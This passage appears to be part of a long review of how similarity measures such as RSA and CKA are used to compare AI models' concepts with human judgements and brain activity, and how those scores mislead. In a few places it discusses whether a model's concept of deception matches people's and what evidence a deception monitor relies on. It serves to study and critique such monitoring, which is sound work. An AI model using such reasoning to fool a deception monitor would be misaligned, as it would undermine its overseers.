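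Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same triplets to two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received a name and a short description of each object, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs. Du and colleagues then derived 66 dimensions from each model's 4.7 million answers. Most were easy to name, and 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension.

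These results are less impressive than they look. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the human number, so the equal numbers aren't a discovery. Two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Du and colleagues also report that the dimensions reached 87.1% of the best possible accuracy for ChatGPT and 85.9% for Gemini, but these figures measure how well each model's dimensions predict that model's own answers, not how well the model agrees with people.

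Unlike people, both models lacked dimensions for particular colours, such as red and black. This isn't surprising for ChatGPT, because a short description of an object may not mention its colour, but it is more surprising for Gemini, which had the photographs. The models also made finer distinctions between kinds of thing. For example, ChatGPT had separate dimensions for fruits and vegetables, and for frozen treats and hot drinks. People seem to rely on a broader dimension for food in this task, although they know the difference between fruits and vegetables. Both models are now very old, so current models may not have the same gaps.

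### The same choice for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. VGG-16 can't be asked which of three photographs is the odd one out, so they found the two that produced the most similar activity in its second-to-last layer and counted the third as its choice. They derived 70 dimensions from 20 million such choices and 68 from the human data.

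Two raters who didn't know which dimensions came from the network judged whether each was mainly visual or mainly semantic (about what a thing is or what people know about it). Semantic dimensions were clearly the most common kind in people. The network had many more visual or mixed dimensions than people did, such as "round", "green" and "stringy".

Many of the network's dimensions still had sensible names, and Mahner and colleagues checked these names in three ways. They made heat maps of the parts of a photograph that raised a dimension's value, generated images to raise it as far as possible, and changed the colour, shape or background of existing photographs. The results largely agreed with the names.

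Mahner and colleagues then compared the network's dimensions directly with the human ones. The similarity tables for people and the network had a correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched dimensions had correlations of up to 0.80. But the network's "animal" dimension was very low for some photographs of animals and high for some photographs of cages and wire mesh. Its "string" dimension also included things that weren't like string, perhaps because they were thin and curved. The earlier checks had missed these mismatches because they didn't compare the network with people.

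People and the network also often made the same choice based on different dimensions. Given two dogs and a bus, for example, a person might pick the bus as the odd one out because it isn't an animal, while a network might pick it because it isn't furry. A score based only on choices would count this as agreement.

VGG-16 dates from 2014, and networks trained differently may be closer to people. CLIP, which learned from captions as well as images, had a smaller visual bias. The task may also explain part of the difference. Mahner and colleagues note that people might rely heavily on visual properties when they recognise an object, even if they rely on meaning when they judge similarity.

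### How much can a model learn from text alone?

A language model that has never processed an image has the opposite weakness. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied LLaMA3-70B, a model trained only to predict text. They gave it examples of descriptions paired with words, then had it supply the word for a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". With 24 examples, it gave exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers took the model's internal activity for each description as its representation of the concept and compared these representations with human judgements.

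The match was good on several tests. On a standard list of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the rank correlation was 0.776, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words near it. The representations also predicted how people rate things on particular scales, such as the speed of animals. The median correlation across 52 such scales was 0.817, and the weakest was for the age associated with items of clothing.

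On the THINGS triplets, LLaMA3-70B agreed with people 52.4% of the time. The noise ceiling was 67.7%, so the model got about 56% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. FastText got about 30% of the way, and vectors for separate dictionary senses of words got 48% of the way. The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. When Xu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the human dimensions from the model's activity, the largest gaps were in colour, followed by texture and shape.

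*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), describes a similar divide for about 4,442 words. Language models recover features that don't depend on the senses or movement much better than those that do. People who are blind from birth also learn about colour mostly by inference, and their knowledge of it differs markedly from that of sighted people. As with Helen Keller, such a gap shows that the concept is understood differently, not necessarily that it is missing.

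The evidence is mixed on whether training on images closes the gap between models and people. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models that process both images and text to rate the similarity of natural objects. The main dimensions behind the ratings corresponded closely to those of human perception. But Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, found no benefit from image training among 77 open models. They gave the models only the names of 128 THINGS objects, and only a few of the models had trained on images. Image training may therefore help mainly when the model is given an image.

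Studdiford and colleagues found that the best predictor of a human-like structure was instruction tuning, which is further training on following instructions. They think this training brings a model's representations closer to people's. That may be right, but they inferred the representations from the models' answers, and a model without instruction tuning may just be bad at answering questions. They also found that GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some much weaker open models, and that FastText did notably well. High capability is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to match human similarity judgements closely.

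### Does the structure stay the same from task to task?

If people have a stable conception of snakes, it should show up whatever task we give them. In 2023, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues tested this in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, using 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. Belgian students had listed properties of each item in Dutch. Americans chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and another group rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The similarity structures from these tasks agreed well despite differences in language and method. Depending on the two tasks compared, one structure accounted for 96%, 84% or 72% of the variance in the other.

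GPT-3 did the same tasks and was less consistent. The structure from its pairwise ratings accounted for less than half of the variance in the structures from its property lists and word choices. Suresh and colleagues suggested that the model might have no stable core of concepts, because a transformer computes each word's representation from the surrounding text.

Most of the problem came from the ratings, however. When GPT-3 listed properties and then checked every property against every item, the resulting structure accounted for 78% to 89% of the variance in the three human structures. GPT-3 may have had a fairly human-like structure but expressed it poorly in ratings from 1 to 7.

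Later work supports this more cautious reading. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models two tasks on 5,000 nouns and used RSA to compare the answers with the models' internal activity. In one task, the model was given a cue and chose the two most related words from a list of 16. In the other, it named any five words it associated with the cue. The choices matched the internal activity much better than the free associations did. Schiekiera and colleagues' explanation is that the lists eventually paired each cue with every other noun, while free associations for different cues seldom overlapped, which left little to compare. Two tasks can therefore give different structures even if the model's internal representations are the same.

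Xu and colleagues also found that the structure in LLaMA3-70B was quite stable within one task when they changed the examples that came before each description. With 24 or more examples, the structure had a correlation of about 0.97 with the one from 120 examples. Du and colleagues found a weaker relation between answers and internal activity in two smaller models, with correlations of 0.55 for a Llama model and 0.38 for a Qwen model that processes images.

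None of these later studies repeats the three-task comparison with people, so they don't show that current models are as consistent as people are. But they do weaken the argument that inconsistent answers mean there are no stable concepts behind them.

### A small correlation with a very small p-value

Researchers also use RSA to compare models with brain activity, and the results often have very low p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true value were zero. It depends on the precision of the measurement as well as the size of the effect.

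CATS Net is a network that learns to represent each category of picture as a list of 20 numbers. In a 2026 study, its developers trained 30 copies from different random starting points and compared each copy's representations of 95 objects with brain scans of 26 people who had named pictures of those objects. The scans covered a part of the visual cortex that is active when people recognise things. The average partial correlation, which removes whatever the network's visual input could explain on its own, was 0.04 (p < 0.001).

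The p-value is low because the 30 copies gave similar scores, with a standard error of 0.004. The average is about nine standard errors above zero, so we can be confident that another copy of CATS Net would also tend to correlate positively with these people's scans. But with a correlation of 0.04, the network's structure accounts for about 0.16% (0.04 squared) of the remaining variance in how the brain activity orders the pairs.

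Even so, CATS Net's 0.04 is better than it sounds, because brain scans are noisy and the noise ceiling was only about 0.25. An ordinary image classifier scored 0.007, and an earlier set of 49 dimensions derived from people's odd-one-out choices scored just 0.056. CATS Net therefore reached 16% of the noise ceiling but about 70% of the score for the dimensions based on human judgements. Du and colleagues also use human dimensions as the benchmark in their own brain comparison, and report that ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60% as well and Gemini's about 85% as well. A reader needs the raw correlation, the noise ceiling and the score of a sensible alternative to interpret such percentages.

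### What follows from a good match

A close match in similarity structure across many varied items is evidence that a model's conception of them resembles ours. The match is closest for categories and general knowledge about concrete objects, and weaker for how things look and feel. The strength of the evidence also depends on confounds and on how well unrelated systems would score.

Similarity scores provide almost no evidence about reference, because distances can match even when the states are about different things, as with the frog and the asteroids. If we copied the table of people's judgements into a spreadsheet, it would correlate perfectly with those judgements, but nobody would say that the spreadsheet has a concept of dogs.

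A match also doesn't show where the shared structure came from. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review evidence that representations learned separately from text, images, sound and brain activity have similar structures. They reject the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as an explanation. The structures could agree because people produced or selected the data, using human senses and living in similar conditions on Earth. In biological terms, the similarity might be partly inherited from us and partly convergent, and RSA can't separate the two.

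A match also doesn't show how a system uses its representations. Xu and colleagues warn that a language model writing ordinary text may not draw on the concepts they measured. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* argues that similarity scores between neural systems matter only if they help us find mechanisms. It gives the example of scientists in the 1960s who found that mammals with a thicker inner region of the kidney can produce more concentrated urine. This correlation was valuable because it helped to confirm how the kidney concentrates urine.

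If a model represented lying as similar to bluffing and very different from making an honest mistake, as people do, its concept of deception would seem similar to ours. But people using a deception monitor would still need separate evidence about the feature they rely on.

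## How similarity scores mislead

A high similarity score is good evidence that two systems share a conception only if systems that don't share one usually score much lower, and often they don't. Two systems can also get a low score even though they do the same job equally well. Most experiments that reveal these problems use small networks or image classifiers, because researchers can build those to differ in a known way and then check whether the score reflects the difference.

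### A high score from a single pixel

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) built pairs of systems that rely on different properties of the same stimuli and compared them with RSA. They call a high score between two such systems a mimic effect.

The simplest example from Dujmović and colleagues uses two systems that measure the similarity of points on a graph. One uses the distance between points, and the other uses the difference in their directions from the origin. Suppose half the points cluster around (1, 8) and half around (8, 1). The centres are 9.9 units apart and their directions differ by 76 degrees, so both systems separate the clusters, and their similarity tables are highly correlated. If the clusters instead lie around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the centres are still 9.9 units apart but lie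 in the same direction, so only the first system separates them and the correlation is low. The correlation changes because the stimuli differ, even though the systems are the same, and Dujmović and colleagues call this a modulation effect.

They then produced both effects in trained networks. One VGG-16 network learned to classify ordinary photographs into ten categories. For a second network, the researchers added a single pixel to every photograph, at a position that depended on the category. This network came to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying photographs perfectly when it was there and performing near chance when it wasn't. The researchers placed the pixels so that the distances between them matched the distances between categories in the first network. On photographs with the pixel, the similarity score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained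 networks. When the pixel positions were unrelated to those distances, the similarity score was much lower, although the second network classified just as well.

Such carefully placed pixels are unlikely to occur by accident, but in another experiment the researchers placed the pixels by hand, using only the way the categories group together. The pictures showed human and animal faces and bodies, and natural and artificial objects. The researchers put pixels for living things closer to each other than to pixels for objects, and pixels for faces closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels matched scans of the human visual cortex as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. When the pixels were placed randomly, the match was significantly worse.

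This experiment is the most worrying of the set because many real properties group things in the same way. Cats are more like dogs than like aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so a network that used only texture could produce much the same similarity table as one that used only shape. Dujmović and colleagues claim only that this could explain the published matches between networks and brains. It could also affect the odd-one-out studies, since their objects fall into similar groups. Mahner and colleagues did find people and a network making the same choices for different reasons.

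Someone who accepts Churchland's theory could reply that two systems with the same similarity structure have the same concepts, whichever properties they use. Fodor and Lepore would disagree, but even a supporter of Churchland has to account for the modulation effect. Two structures can match on one set of pictures and not on another, so showing that they are the same requires testing them on a wide range of pictures.

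### Similarity that comes from the pictures

When two networks process the same pictures, some of the similarity between their activity comes from the pictures. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to produce similar activity in a network's early layers, whatever its weights are.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed that centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, can score two random networks as more alike than two related ones. They made the random networks by adding large random noise to every weight of ResNet-18, a trained image classifier. On 20 pictures, the first layers of these networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original ResNet-18 and a copy trained a little further on similar pictures scored only 0.95, although they should have had far more in common.

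To correct for this, Cui and colleagues subtract the part of each network's similarity table that the pixels can predict:

corrected K = K − αK₀

K is the network's table, K₀ is the table of similarities between the raw pictures, and α is the number that leaves the smallest remainder. After this correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. The trained pair now correctly scores higher, but 0.43 is still high for two random networks. A reader who saw only that number might take it for moderate similarity.

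The researchers also compared 50 classifiers trained on small pictures with one trained on a much larger collection, and checked how many of the 50 scored higher than random networks did. All of them should have scored higher in the early layers, where classifiers tend to learn similar features. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 did with corrected CKA. With uncorrected CKA, 28% or none did, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks. RSA needed the correction too. In the first block, when the random networks came from added noise, only 18% of the classifiers scored higher before correction and 100% did after it. In the last four blocks, no more than 4% scored higher with any version, perhaps because the classifiers really do differ there.

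The correction can also remove too much. If both networks have learned something that correlates with pixel similarity, the subtraction removes that too. It therefore makes sense to report both the corrected and uncorrected scores.

### Simple features can drown out complicated ones

Even when a network uses two features equally, one of them may almost entirely determine which inputs produce similar activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two facts about strings of 32 ones and zeros. The easy fact was the value of one particular digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to report both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy fact accounted for far more of the variance in activity. In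 a plot of the two main directions of variation, the strings formed two tight clusters, one for each value of the easy fact, and the hard fact had almost no effect on their positions.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard fact first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. Most of the rest seems to arise because there are many ways to compute a hard feature, so a network can spread it over several patterns of activity.

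A made-up example shows how this affects a similarity score. Suppose each of three networks represents one easy and one hard feature, both of which are either present or absent. A difference in the easy feature adds 36 to the squared distance between two inputs, and a difference in the hard feature adds 4. Networks A and B share only the hard feature, while A and C share only the easy one. Over a large random sample of inputs, the correlation between the squared distances in A and B is

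4² / (36² + 4²) = 16/1,312 ≈ 0.01

The similarity score for A and C is 1,296/1,312, or about 0.99. A and C seem almost identical and the other pair seems unrelated, even though each pair shares exactly one feature.

Lampinen and colleagues found a similar result when they used RSA on real networks. Two networks that each computed whether two sums were odd or even could seem less similar to each other than to a network that computed only simple features.

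A feature with little variance can still strongly affect the output. When the researchers pushed a network's activity along the direction for the hard fact, they could reverse its answer about that fact on every string without changing its answer about the easy one. The push could be smaller than the one needed to reverse the easy answer.

The simplest feature doesn't always dominate. In one experiment, ResNets that learned to report the colour, texture and shape of objects represented shape most strongly, although colour was the easiest to learn. Features with more possible values also tended to take up more of the variance. Researchers therefore have to measure which features dominate rather than assume the simple ones do.

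This is a serious problem when comparing conceptions of deception. A passage's topic and language are much easier to detect than whether the speaker means to mislead, so people and a model could agree about which passages are alike based on topic alone. Matched passages like the two about the car seller would avoid this because they share a topic.

### The same function with different representations

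A low score can be just as misleading as a high one. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks simple enough to analyse completely. These have two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and no other operations, so an input x produces hidden activity W₁x and output W₂W₁x. For any matrix Q that has an inverse, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, but the hidden activity changes.

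If a network copies two numbers and its hidden layer also holds plain copies of them, the item c = [1, 1] is 1 unit from both a = [1, 0] and b = [0, 1] in that layer. Multiplying the first hidden neuron's activity by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every possible input. But in the hidden layer, c is now 10 units from b and still 1 unit from a.

Braun and colleagues worked out every solution of this kind and found that the hidden layer can take almost any arrangement. For example, they arranged the hidden activity for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's answers about those items. In a more realistic network that classifies handwritten digits, they arranged the hidden activity for 1,024 digits into a picture of two elephants, and the network still put every training image in the same class as before.

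Two networks can have identical hidden activity and still compute different functions, because their outgoing weights differ. When Braun and colleagues let networks drift at random among solutions to the same task, the RSA scores between flexible solutions rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function.

RSA does become informative if something forces the networks to minimize their weights or activity. If two networks do the same task with the smallest possible weights, their similarity tables must match, because the tables depend only on the task and the data. The same is true of two networks that keep hidden activity and outgoing weights as small as possible. But the two constraints produce different tables, so a network under one won't perfectly match a network under the other, even if they do the same thing.

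Braun and colleagues show that requiring a network to be robust to noise in its weights is enough to push it towards an economical solution. Requiring good performance on new data isn't enough, and neither is requiring robustness to noisy inputs. This gives defenders of RSA a possible argument, since connections in the brain are noisy and some ways of training networks also favour small weights. However, the proofs cover only the simplest networks, so anyone who relies on this argument should check whether it applies to the systems they are comparing.

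### Where the ring starts

The networks with elephants in them are contrived, but Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found a case that arises in ordinary training and involves stimuli with a symmetry, such as compass directions.

Suppose four neurons represent directions. Each has a preferred direction, and its activity is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the stimulus, or zero if the cosine is negative. If the preferred directions are north, east, south and west, then north and east activate different neurons. We can measure the similarity of two stimuli by multiplying each neuron's activities for them and adding up the products, which gives 0 for north and east. If we turn all four preferred directions by 45 degrees, north and east each activate two neurons at about 0.71 and have one of those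 neurons in common, so their similarity is 0.5. More generally, turning the preferred directions by an angle φ between 0 and 90 degrees gives a similarity of sin φ cos φ. Every version contains the same information about direction, and the next layer can extract it equally well.

To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers trained 1,000 small networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of a handwritten Japanese character. Each network ended up with its ring of neurons starting at a different angle. The starting angle had no clear relation to how well a network reconstructed the character (r = 0.03). But the CKA between two networks fell sharply as the difference between their starting angles grew (r = −0.91).

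The effect shrinks when more neurons cover the same ring. In the simple model, the similarity of two directions can vary by up to 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.025 with 16. Adding neurons doesn't always help, because training sometimes left a larger network with only four neurons that mattered. This is probably a minor worry for most concepts, since concepts such as dogs and buses don't resemble rotations. It could matter more for things that people arrange in a circle, such as hues or months.

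### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim based on similarity scores is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that models become more alike as they improve because they all come to represent the same underlying reality. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and they expect it to hold even when some models learn from images and others from text. One argument for it is that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so networks that learn more tasks are more likely to end up with similar ones. If the hypothesis is right and human concepts reflect the same reality, capable models might come to share many of our concepts without anyone intending it.

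Huh and colleagues gave vision models a set of pictures and language models the matching captions. The better the language model, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) asked how much of this trend came from the size of the models.

They used two main kinds of measure. Linear CKA compares the overall structure of two representations. Put the activity of one network in a table X, with a row for each of n items and a column for each of d neurons, and do the same for the other network in a table Y. Subtract the average from each column. Then

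CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squares of all the entries in M. The top of the fraction pairs every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other and measures how strongly they vary together. The bottom does the same within each network, so that identical networks score 1.

The other measure, mutual nearest neighbours, compares only which items are close to which, not how far apart they are. For each item, we list the k most similar items in each network and find the fraction that appear on both lists. If k is 10 and the two lists for "dog" share four items, "dog" contributes 0.4. The score is the average over all items.

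### What unrelated networks score

The null baseline of a similarity measure is the score it gives to two unrelated representations. For CKA, this score can be very high, though we might expect it to be about 0.

Suppose two unrelated networks have 1,000 neurons each, and we record them on 1,001 items. For simplicity, suppose the neurons within each network are independent and have a variance of 1. The sample covariance of two unrelated neurons is hardly ever exactly zero, so its square is almost always positive, and averages 1/(n − 1) for n items, or 1/1,000 here. There are a million pairs of neurons across the two networks, so the numerator of CKA, which sums these squares, is about 1,000. Within each network, the squared covariances of neurons with themselves add up to about 1,000, and chance covariances between different neurons add about 1,000 more. The denominator is therefore about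 2,000, and the CKA of the two unrelated networks is about 0.5.

With d neurons in each network and n items, the baseline is roughly d/(n + d). For 1,000 neurons, it is about 0.09 with 10,000 items and about 0.91 with 100. Correlations between real neurons lower the baseline, much as having fewer neurons would, but usually not to zero. The ResNet comparison above used only 20 pictures, which may partly explain why the random networks still scored 0.43 after correction.

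The baseline for nearest-neighbour overlap is much lower. For two unrelated networks, the average fraction of an item's k nearest neighbours that appear on both lists is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 items, this is 0.01, however many neurons the networks have.

Larger models usually have more neurons in each layer, so if researchers test them all on the same items, CKA will tend to rise with size even if nothing else changes. Gröger and colleagues show that this also happens when two networks have something in common. If the number of items stays fixed while the networks get wider, CKA approaches 1 whatever the true similarity is.

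RSA doesn't have this problem, and its baseline stayed near zero in Gröger and colleagues' simulations. CKA is inflated mainly because it includes each item's similarity to itself, which is high in every network, while RSA compares only different items. The models' size therefore doesn't explain the correlations between people and models in the odd-one-out studies.

### Picking the best pair of layers

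Researchers often don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare them all and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers. If all 1,024 scores were independent and due to chance, the highest would typically be a little over three standard deviations above the average. Scores from neighbouring layers aren't independent, because the layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller. But comparing deeper models still gives more chances for a high score. This problem affects every similarity measure, including RSA.

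Gröger and colleagues correct for both size and selection by shuffling. They keep the items in one model in order and shuffle them in the other, so that the activity for a picture of a dog might be paired with the activity for a caption about a bridge. They then calculate the score again and repeat this at least 200 times. The threshold τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. The corrected score is

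(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and anything below the threshold counts as 0. For example, an impressive-looking CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52 becomes 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17.

Researchers who report the best pair of layers have to choose the best pair again after each shuffle. If they instead corrected every pair separately and then chose the highest corrected score, deeper models would still have an advantage.

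### What is left of the hypothesis

Gröger and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. Correction reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. With a version of CKA that has a built-in correction for size, the correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. The correlation for nearest neighbours hardly changed, going from 0.85 to 0.84, and it stayed about the same when they counted the 100 nearest neighbours instead of the nearest 10.

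All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so vision and language models have some overall structure in common. But there is little evidence that they share more of it as they improve. Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an Aristotelian one, which says that as models become more capable, they converge on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart things are. For example, two models might both place lying close to bluffing and fraud, but at different distances from cooking. This is a weaker claim, since any two models with the same overall structure also have the same neighbours.

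The new hypothesis may not hold for every kind of data. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models trained on electrical recordings of brain activity with vision and language models. The brain models were given recordings from six people watching *The Big Bang Theory*, and the other models processed the same scenes. The researchers rated a brain model as better if its activity more accurately predicted standard properties of the recordings. Better brain models had more overall structure in common with language models, as measured by CKA, but did not consistently share more neighbours with them. This is the opposite of what Gröger and colleagues found, though the sample is small.

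Waehner and colleagues also had to change the correction. Brain activity at one moment is similar to activity a moment later, and neighbouring scenes in a television episode are also similar. Ordinary shuffling would destroy this smoothness and make the baseline too low, so they shifted one whole recording in time against the other. This keeps each recording smooth but breaks the match between them. In one comparison, the raw overlap of neighbours increased with the size of the brain model, but the baseline increased about as fast.

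Shuffling also can't remove the mimic effect. If one network uses texture and another uses shape, their similarity tables may match because cats and dogs are alike in both texture and shape. Shuffling the pictures breaks that match too, so the original score will be well above the threshold. A corrected score can show that two systems respond to related properties of the stimuli, but not that they respond to the same property.

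### How defenders can respond

Researchers who use similarity scores have good answers to several of these problems. Dujmović and colleagues say they object to certain inferences from RSA, not to the method. They recommend more varied stimuli and controlled experiments that separate properties which usually go together. For instance, a researcher could add pictures of furry cushions and hairless cats to find out whether a score depends on texture. Researchers can also choose stimuli on which two models make conflicting predictions. RSA also works well for testing a definite hypothesis, such as whether brightness explains which pictures produce similar responses in a brain area, because the researcher then knows what the comparison table represents.

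Corrected scores remove much of the inflation from size and from choosing layers, and they take little computing time. For a single pair of layers, 200 shuffles add about 20 milliseconds to a CKA calculation on an old graphics card.

A different response is to measure only what matters for a task. Decision variable correlation compares two systems this way on tasks such as telling dogs from cats. For each system, the researcher finds the weighted sum of activity that best separates the two categories. The value of this sum for a picture is the decision variable. It might be high for an obvious dog and close to zero for a dog that could pass for a cat. The researcher then correlates the two systems' decision variables across the dogs and, separately, across the cats.

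Suppose three systems classify the same four dogs correctly. The first gives them values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the second gives 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the third gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first two have a correlation of 1 because the same dogs are easy or hard for both. The first and third have a correlation of −1, although both classify every dog correctly. The comparison includes only dogs because, if it included other animals, any two accurate systems would agree just by classifying them correctly.

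In 2025, Qian, Geisler and Wei used this measure to compare image classifiers with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. The classifiers agreed with one another about as well as the monkeys did, but they agreed less well with the monkeys, and more accurate classifiers agreed with them even less. The measure should also detect a network that relies on a single pixel. That pixel is in the same place in every picture of a dog, so the network's decision variable probably wouldn't track how dog-like each animal is. But like any probe, the weighted sum may pick up information that the system doesn't use.

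These answers make similarity scores more trustworthy as measures of similarity structure, but they don't address the results from Braun and colleagues. If two networks can have the same hidden activity and use it differently, even a better score can't show how a network uses that activity.

### A checklist for similarity claims

Someone who reads that a model represents things the way people do could check the following:

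- What simpler property would sort these items in the same way, and did the researchers include items that separate it from the concept?
- What do untrained or unrelated networks score on the same items?
- If the measure is CKA, are there many more items than neurons, or did the researchers correct for size?
- Did they report the best of many layers, and if so, did they make the same choice when they worked out the baseline?
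- How well do two groups of people agree with each other on these items?
- Does the result hold for a different set of items and for a different kind of measure?
- If the claim is about what the model does, is there any evidence besides the score?

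## Evidence from how features originate in training

Similarity scores compare finished systems, but biologists also ask where a part came from. A person and a neural network have no common ancestor, so nothing in a network can be homologous to anything in a brain in the strict biological sense. Still, human concepts shape some features more than others as they form during training.

### Three kinds of history

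Some vision networks learn from pictures alone. If one of them forms a feature for faces, it does so independently of the face-sensitive cells in people's brains, but in response to similar input. This is convergence, like the separate evolution of eyes in squid and fish, and it doesn't require words. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) examines a model trained on images recorded from one child's point of view and transcripts of what the child's parents said. Some of the model's neurons recognised kinds of object that were missing from its learned vocabulary.

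A language model forms its features while learning to predict text written by people who already had concepts of deception, headaches and bridges. This resembles cultural transmission, in which people learn ideas and skills from one another.

Some models are also derived from other models. Fine-tuning starts from a copy of an existing model's weights and trains it further, so neuron 512 in the new model corresponds to neuron 512 in the old one. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs and need not copy any weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B was made using both methods, since its developers fine-tuned a Llama model on text that DeepSeek-R1 had written. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) compares this model's features with those of the original Llama model. If a feature survives fine-tuning, it is natural to call the old and new versions homologous.

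Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, grouped models by how well their layers matched different areas of the human brain. Language models often fell into families such as Llama and Qwen. This grouping doesn't prove that developers copied weights from one model to another, because models in a family usually share a design and much of their training data, even if their developers trained each one from scratch.

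### Does learning from text count as descent?

A model's concept arguably descends from the human concept, because it depends on that concept. If nobody had ever had a concept of deception, people would have written different texts, and a model trained on those texts would have learned different features.

The best evidence of common origin is a shared detail that the function doesn't require, like the blind spot in the eyes of cows and fish. The stars of Orion are at very different distances from us, and people group them together because of how they look from Earth and because of tradition. A language model with a feature for Orion almost certainly got that grouping from people. A feature for hot and cold is weaker evidence, because the distinction might be useful to any system that had to deal with the physical world.

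The case against treating features as descended from human concepts is that text doesn't contain the mechanism behind a concept. An animal inherits genes that help build its eyes, but a language model receives only traces of how people used their concepts and has to build its own way of predicting those traces. Similarly, a tracker learns about deer from their hoofprints, but the tracker's idea of a deer isn't descended from the deer.

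This objection may also imply that children never acquire other people's concepts, since children too learn from traces of those concepts in speech and behaviour. When a parent points out Orion, we say that the child has acquired the parent's concept, and philosophers who tie meaning to a shared language have a theory of why. But a child, unlike a language model, also inherits a human brain and human senses, which make the child likely to reconstruct the concept in much the same way as the parent did.

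A language model therefore seems able to inherit what a concept groups together, but not the mechanism that groups them. Whether a feature and a human concept are the same depends on the level at which they are compared, as it does for the wings of birds and bats. A "deception" feature could get its content from human writers and still work quite differently from anything in a human brain.

### Following a feature through training

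Researchers could study how a feature formed by training a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and looking for matching features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) avoids this method because retraining an autoencoder changes which features it finds. A feature that seemed to vanish between two checkpoints might still be in the network and only be missing from the second autoencoder.

A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints at once. For each token x, it receives the activity of every checkpoint, then reconstructs the activity of each:

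f(x) = σ(Σ E_θ a_θ(x) + b)

â_θ(x) = D_θ f(x) + b_θ

Here a_θ(x) is the activity of checkpoint θ, and â_θ(x) is its reconstruction. E_θ and D_θ are the crosscoder's encoder and decoder weights for that checkpoint, b and b_θ are constants, and σ is a function that sets most features to zero. All the checkpoints share the list f(x), which contains one activation per feature, but D_θ stores a separate direction for each feature at each checkpoint.

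The length of this direction shows how strongly the feature is present. Training penalises the feature's activation multiplied by the length, so the direction shrinks almost to nothing at any checkpoint where the feature doesn't help. Suppose a feature's direction is [0, 0] at the first checkpoint, [0.8, −0.6] at the second and [0.6, 0.8] at the third. The feature is absent at the first checkpoint, and its direction has a length of 1 at the next two. The direction turns by 90 degrees between the second and third.

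*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) followed features through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, from random weights to the end of training at step 143,000. Most features had one of two histories. Some were present before training began, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points.

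Most of the features that formed in training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is about as long as they could last, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later. A typical feature must therefore have survived almost to the end of training.

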